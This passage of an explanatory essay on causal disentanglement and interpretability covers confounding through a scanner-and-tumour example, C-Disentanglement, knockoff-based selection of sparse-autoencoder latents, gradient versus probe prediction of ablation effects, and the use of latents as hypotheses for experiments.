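A representation, in turn, is disentangled if each latent Mⱼ has some factor Gᵢ that shields it from the rest. In other words, once an experimenter fixes Gᵢ, forcing the other factors to change has no effect on Mⱼ. The degree of violation is the distance between two distributions:

d( p(Mⱼ | do(Gᵢ)),  p(Mⱼ | do(Gᵢ, other factors)) )

For each latent and factor Gᵢ, we take the largest distance over the values of the other factors and average it over the values of Gᵢ. We then choose the factor with the smallest average, which is the latent's score. In the archive, a latent equal to s scores 0 because changing the tumour doesn't affect it. The other latent in the scanner-first pair, t − 0.2 − 0.6s, scores 0.3. Forcing the scanner to A or B with the tumour fixed moves this latent 0.3 away from its average, while forcing the tumour with the scanner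 fixed moves it 0.5. The tumour-first pair also contains a latent that scores 0.3, so both uncorrelated pairs fail. The plain pair of t and s passes, despite its correlation of 0.6.

This definition gives the right answer, but applying it requires intervening on the true factors. A laboratory can rescan a slide, but it can't add a tumour to tissue while leaving everything else unchanged. Researchers therefore use these measures mostly on synthetic images, and Reddy and colleagues created the Candle data set for this purpose.

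Training with such a definition requires information about the confounder. *C-Disentanglement* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) gets it from experts, who choose a set of labels to stand in for the confounder. Its method, a VAE called cdVAE, groups the training images by these labels and requires the latents to be independent within each group, but not overall. Khemakhem and colleagues similarly require latents to be independent given an auxiliary variable.

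Liu and colleagues use labels to train cdVAE, so the method isn't label-free with respect to the confounder. On the Candle dataset, cdVAE scored 0.35 for unconfoundedness, Reddy and colleagues' measure of whether different factors occupy separate sets of latents. The best competing method scored 0.20. A conditional VAE that also received the labels scored 0.12, so the labels don't explain all of the improvement.

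They also trained classifiers to recognise shapes in images where colour was partly associated with shape, then tested them on images without this association. When half the training images had the association, accuracy fell from 94.6% to 84.4% for cdVAE and from 93.6% to 80.7% for β-VAE. Using some information about the confounder reduced the drop, but most of it remained.

The method's guarantee requires the labels to cover every true confounder, which nobody can verify from the images. Some labels also fail to distinguish between candidate pairs of latents. If experts grouped the invented archive by hospital, the scanner would be constant within each group, so the scanner-first latents would be independent within both groups, and so would the plain pair of t and s. The grouping would rule out the tumour-first pair, but it would not show whether the scanner contributes 0.6 or 0.

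### Tests on sparse-autoencoder latents

Researchers usually select sparse-autoencoder latents by correlation, recording which ones are active when a behaviour occurs. They then often ablate or steer the latents they selected.

With thousands of latents, some will correlate with any label by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses this with knockoffs, artificial variables that imitate the real latents. Each knockoff has the same correlations with the other latents as the original does, but provides no information about the label beyond what the real latents contain. Enkhbayar trained a sparse logistic classifier on real and artificial latents together and gave each real latent a score:

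W = |weight of the latent| − |weight of its knockoff|

An uninformative latent is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it by the same margin. The number of clear losers therefore gives an estimate of how many clear winners won by luck. For a target of 10% false discoveries, the method looks for the smallest threshold τ at which

(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −τ) / (number with W ≥ τ) ≤ 0.1

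Enkhbayar applied this to an autoencoder for Pythia-70M, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Of the 512 most active latents, 129 passed at a threshold of 0.158. At most 11 latents can have lost by that margin, because 12 would have pushed the ratio above 0.1.

The 10% figure is less certain than it appears, because the guarantee requires knowing the distribution of the latents, which Enkhbayar approximates with a Gaussian. Sparse latents are often exactly zero, which a Gaussian doesn't capture, and one of the ten highest-scoring latents was active on only 5% of inputs. The 75% of latents that did not pass are also not necessarily noise or spurious correlation, although Enkhbayar describes them that way. The test checks whether a latent adds information to all the others, so two latents that duplicate each other would both count as uninformative, however well each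 predicts sentiment.

Controlling false discoveries also doesn't address confounding, because a confounded association is still real. With tumour status t as the label and the scanner-first pair as the latents, t = 0.2 + 0.6z₁ + z₂. Both latents add information about the tumour, so a perfect test would select the scanner latent as a true discovery. Because the test involves no intervention, it supports only a claim about association.

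Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that these scores do not, in general, predict the effect of changing a latent. Observed activations show how the output varies only along directions in which the activations vary. Two models could therefore agree on every observed activation but respond differently to a change in some other direction. Every correlation, test or probe computed from the observations would be the same for both models, although steering would have different effects.

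For a language model with known weights, the gradient supplies the missing information. If F is the output, H the activations and Δ the change that an intervention makes to them, its approximate effect is

α = average of Δ(H) · ∇F(H)

Guo and colleagues compare α with ρ, the change that a linear probe would predict, and split the gap exactly:

ρ − α = curvature + omitted variables − covariance

The curvature term arises when the model's response is nonlinear, and the covariance term arises when the size of the edit correlates with the model's sensitivity across inputs. The omitted-variable term covers whatever normally varies with the latent but stays fixed during the intervention. In the archive, a probe fitted to s alone predicts that changing s from 0 to 1 raises the score by 0.6, but the gradient with respect to s, with t held fixed, is 0. The entire gap is the omitted-variable term,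 because tumours usually accompany scanner A.

They tested four language models on tasks such as naming capitals and doing simple sums, and used the probability of the correct answer as the output. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether ablating a single latent would raise or lower that probability. The last column shows the share of cases in which the probe predicted almost no change but the gradient predicted a change.

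| Model | Gradient correct | Probe correct | Probe predicts almost no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 4% |

The probe does so badly partly because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of no change as wrong. It reads only the last word position, where many of the latents were never active. With a score of 17%, the other 83% therefore includes predictions of no change, not just predictions in the wrong direction. Still, the comparison supports using gradients to choose which latents to ablate. Sets chosen this way also had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation or probe weight, on every model and task.

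Gradients work best for small changes. Mueller and colleagues found large side effects when they used a strength of five times a latent's highest observed activation, and at that strength the approximation failed for most latents. A gradient also measures only the edit that the researcher specifies. In the scanner-first pair, the gradient of the score along z₁ is 0.6, which is correct for an edit to z₁ but wrong as a prediction of what rescanning would do.

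Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied the simplest latents, those that respond to one word and its variants. What such a latent should do can be inferred from the word itself, so the test needs no human labels. They ablated the latents throughout the layers of several language models and measured the change in the word's logit, the raw score that the model turns into a probability. In 178 of 208 layer tests, ablating these latents lowered the logit more than ablating other latents of similar activity did.

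"Necessary" is a strong word for these effects. Just over half of the latents responded to ordinary nouns, and ablating one lowered its word's logit by 0.063 on average. If the other logits stay the same, that reduces the word's odds against any other word by about 6%. The study also provides little evidence about latents for broader influences such as a writing style or a scanner.

The results depended heavily on who had trained the autoencoder. The word's rank stayed close to its original value after 96–98% of ablations with the published LlamaScope family, compared with 62–71% with the GemmaScope family on Gemma 2 models. In LlamaScope, this was apparently because other latents carried the same information. With such redundancy, an ablation that changes little is only weak evidence that a confounder has no effect. Cho and colleagues recommend repeating causal tests whenever the autoencoder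 changes.

A single average can also hide how a latent's effects vary between contexts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed individual latents from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and compared each latent's effects on the logits of all words. This comparison uses no labels, although they chose the latents using tasks with known answers. Few latents had the same kind of effect in every context. Latents linked to facts, such as which country a city is in, tended to have effects along several directions, while the effects of latents linked to operations, such as copying a word from earlier in the text, were mostly scattered.

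A scanner latent could behave similarly, raising the tumour score on pale tissue and lowering it on dark tissue. Its average effect might then be close to zero, even though it changed many diagnoses. It would be better to report the effect separately for different kinds of slide.

### Latents as hypotheses to test

Guo and colleagues defend discovery scores as a way to find candidates, as long as any claim about an intervention rests on evidence from that intervention. This seems the most convincing case for separated latents. A laboratory can't run a physical experiment for everything that might influence a slide, but it can test a few candidates. Those candidates may well fail the test. Kendiukhov, for example, found that suppressing transcription factors in cells rarely changed the latents associated with their target genes.

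Rescanning already measures a scanner's effect without any latents, but only if somebody thinks of testing the scanner. Latents are most useful when nobody knows what to vary. For the fading lamp, an investigation could go like this:

1. Separate the embedding into latents without labels.
2. Use gradients or ablation to find the latents that affect the tumour score.
3. Look at the slides on which each of these latents is high or low, and guess a physical cause. If one latent is high on dim images, the lamp is a suspect.
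4. Scan the same slides at two lamp settings, and record how the score and all the latents change.
5. Put the latent's original value back into the representation of the dim scan, and see how far the score recovers.

Suppose dimming the lamp lowers a slide's score from 0.70 to 0.50, and restoring the latent raises it to 0.65. Then 0.15 of the 0.20 drop depends on that latent, and the other 0.05 comes through other parts of the network. The tissue is the same in both scans, so the tumour itself cannot explain the change, even if the latent also contains some information about tumours.

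Paired scans would also expose the problem with the scanner-first latents. When a tumour slide moves from scanner A to scanner B, z₁ falls from 1 to 0, which by itself would lower the score by 0.6. But z₂ rises from 0.2 to 0.8, which raises the score by the same amount, so it stays at 1. The experiment gives the correct total effect of zero and also shows that z₂, which looked like a tumour latent, changes with the scanner.

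Some influences cannot be tested with such an experiment. The old lamp may be gone, the tissue may have deteriorated, and sequencing destroys the cells it measures. For these cases, D'Amour suggests sensitivity analysis, which gives the range of causal effects that fit the data. In the example with three causes, that range runs at least from −0.15 to 0.225, so the data do not determine whether the causes raise or lower the outcome.
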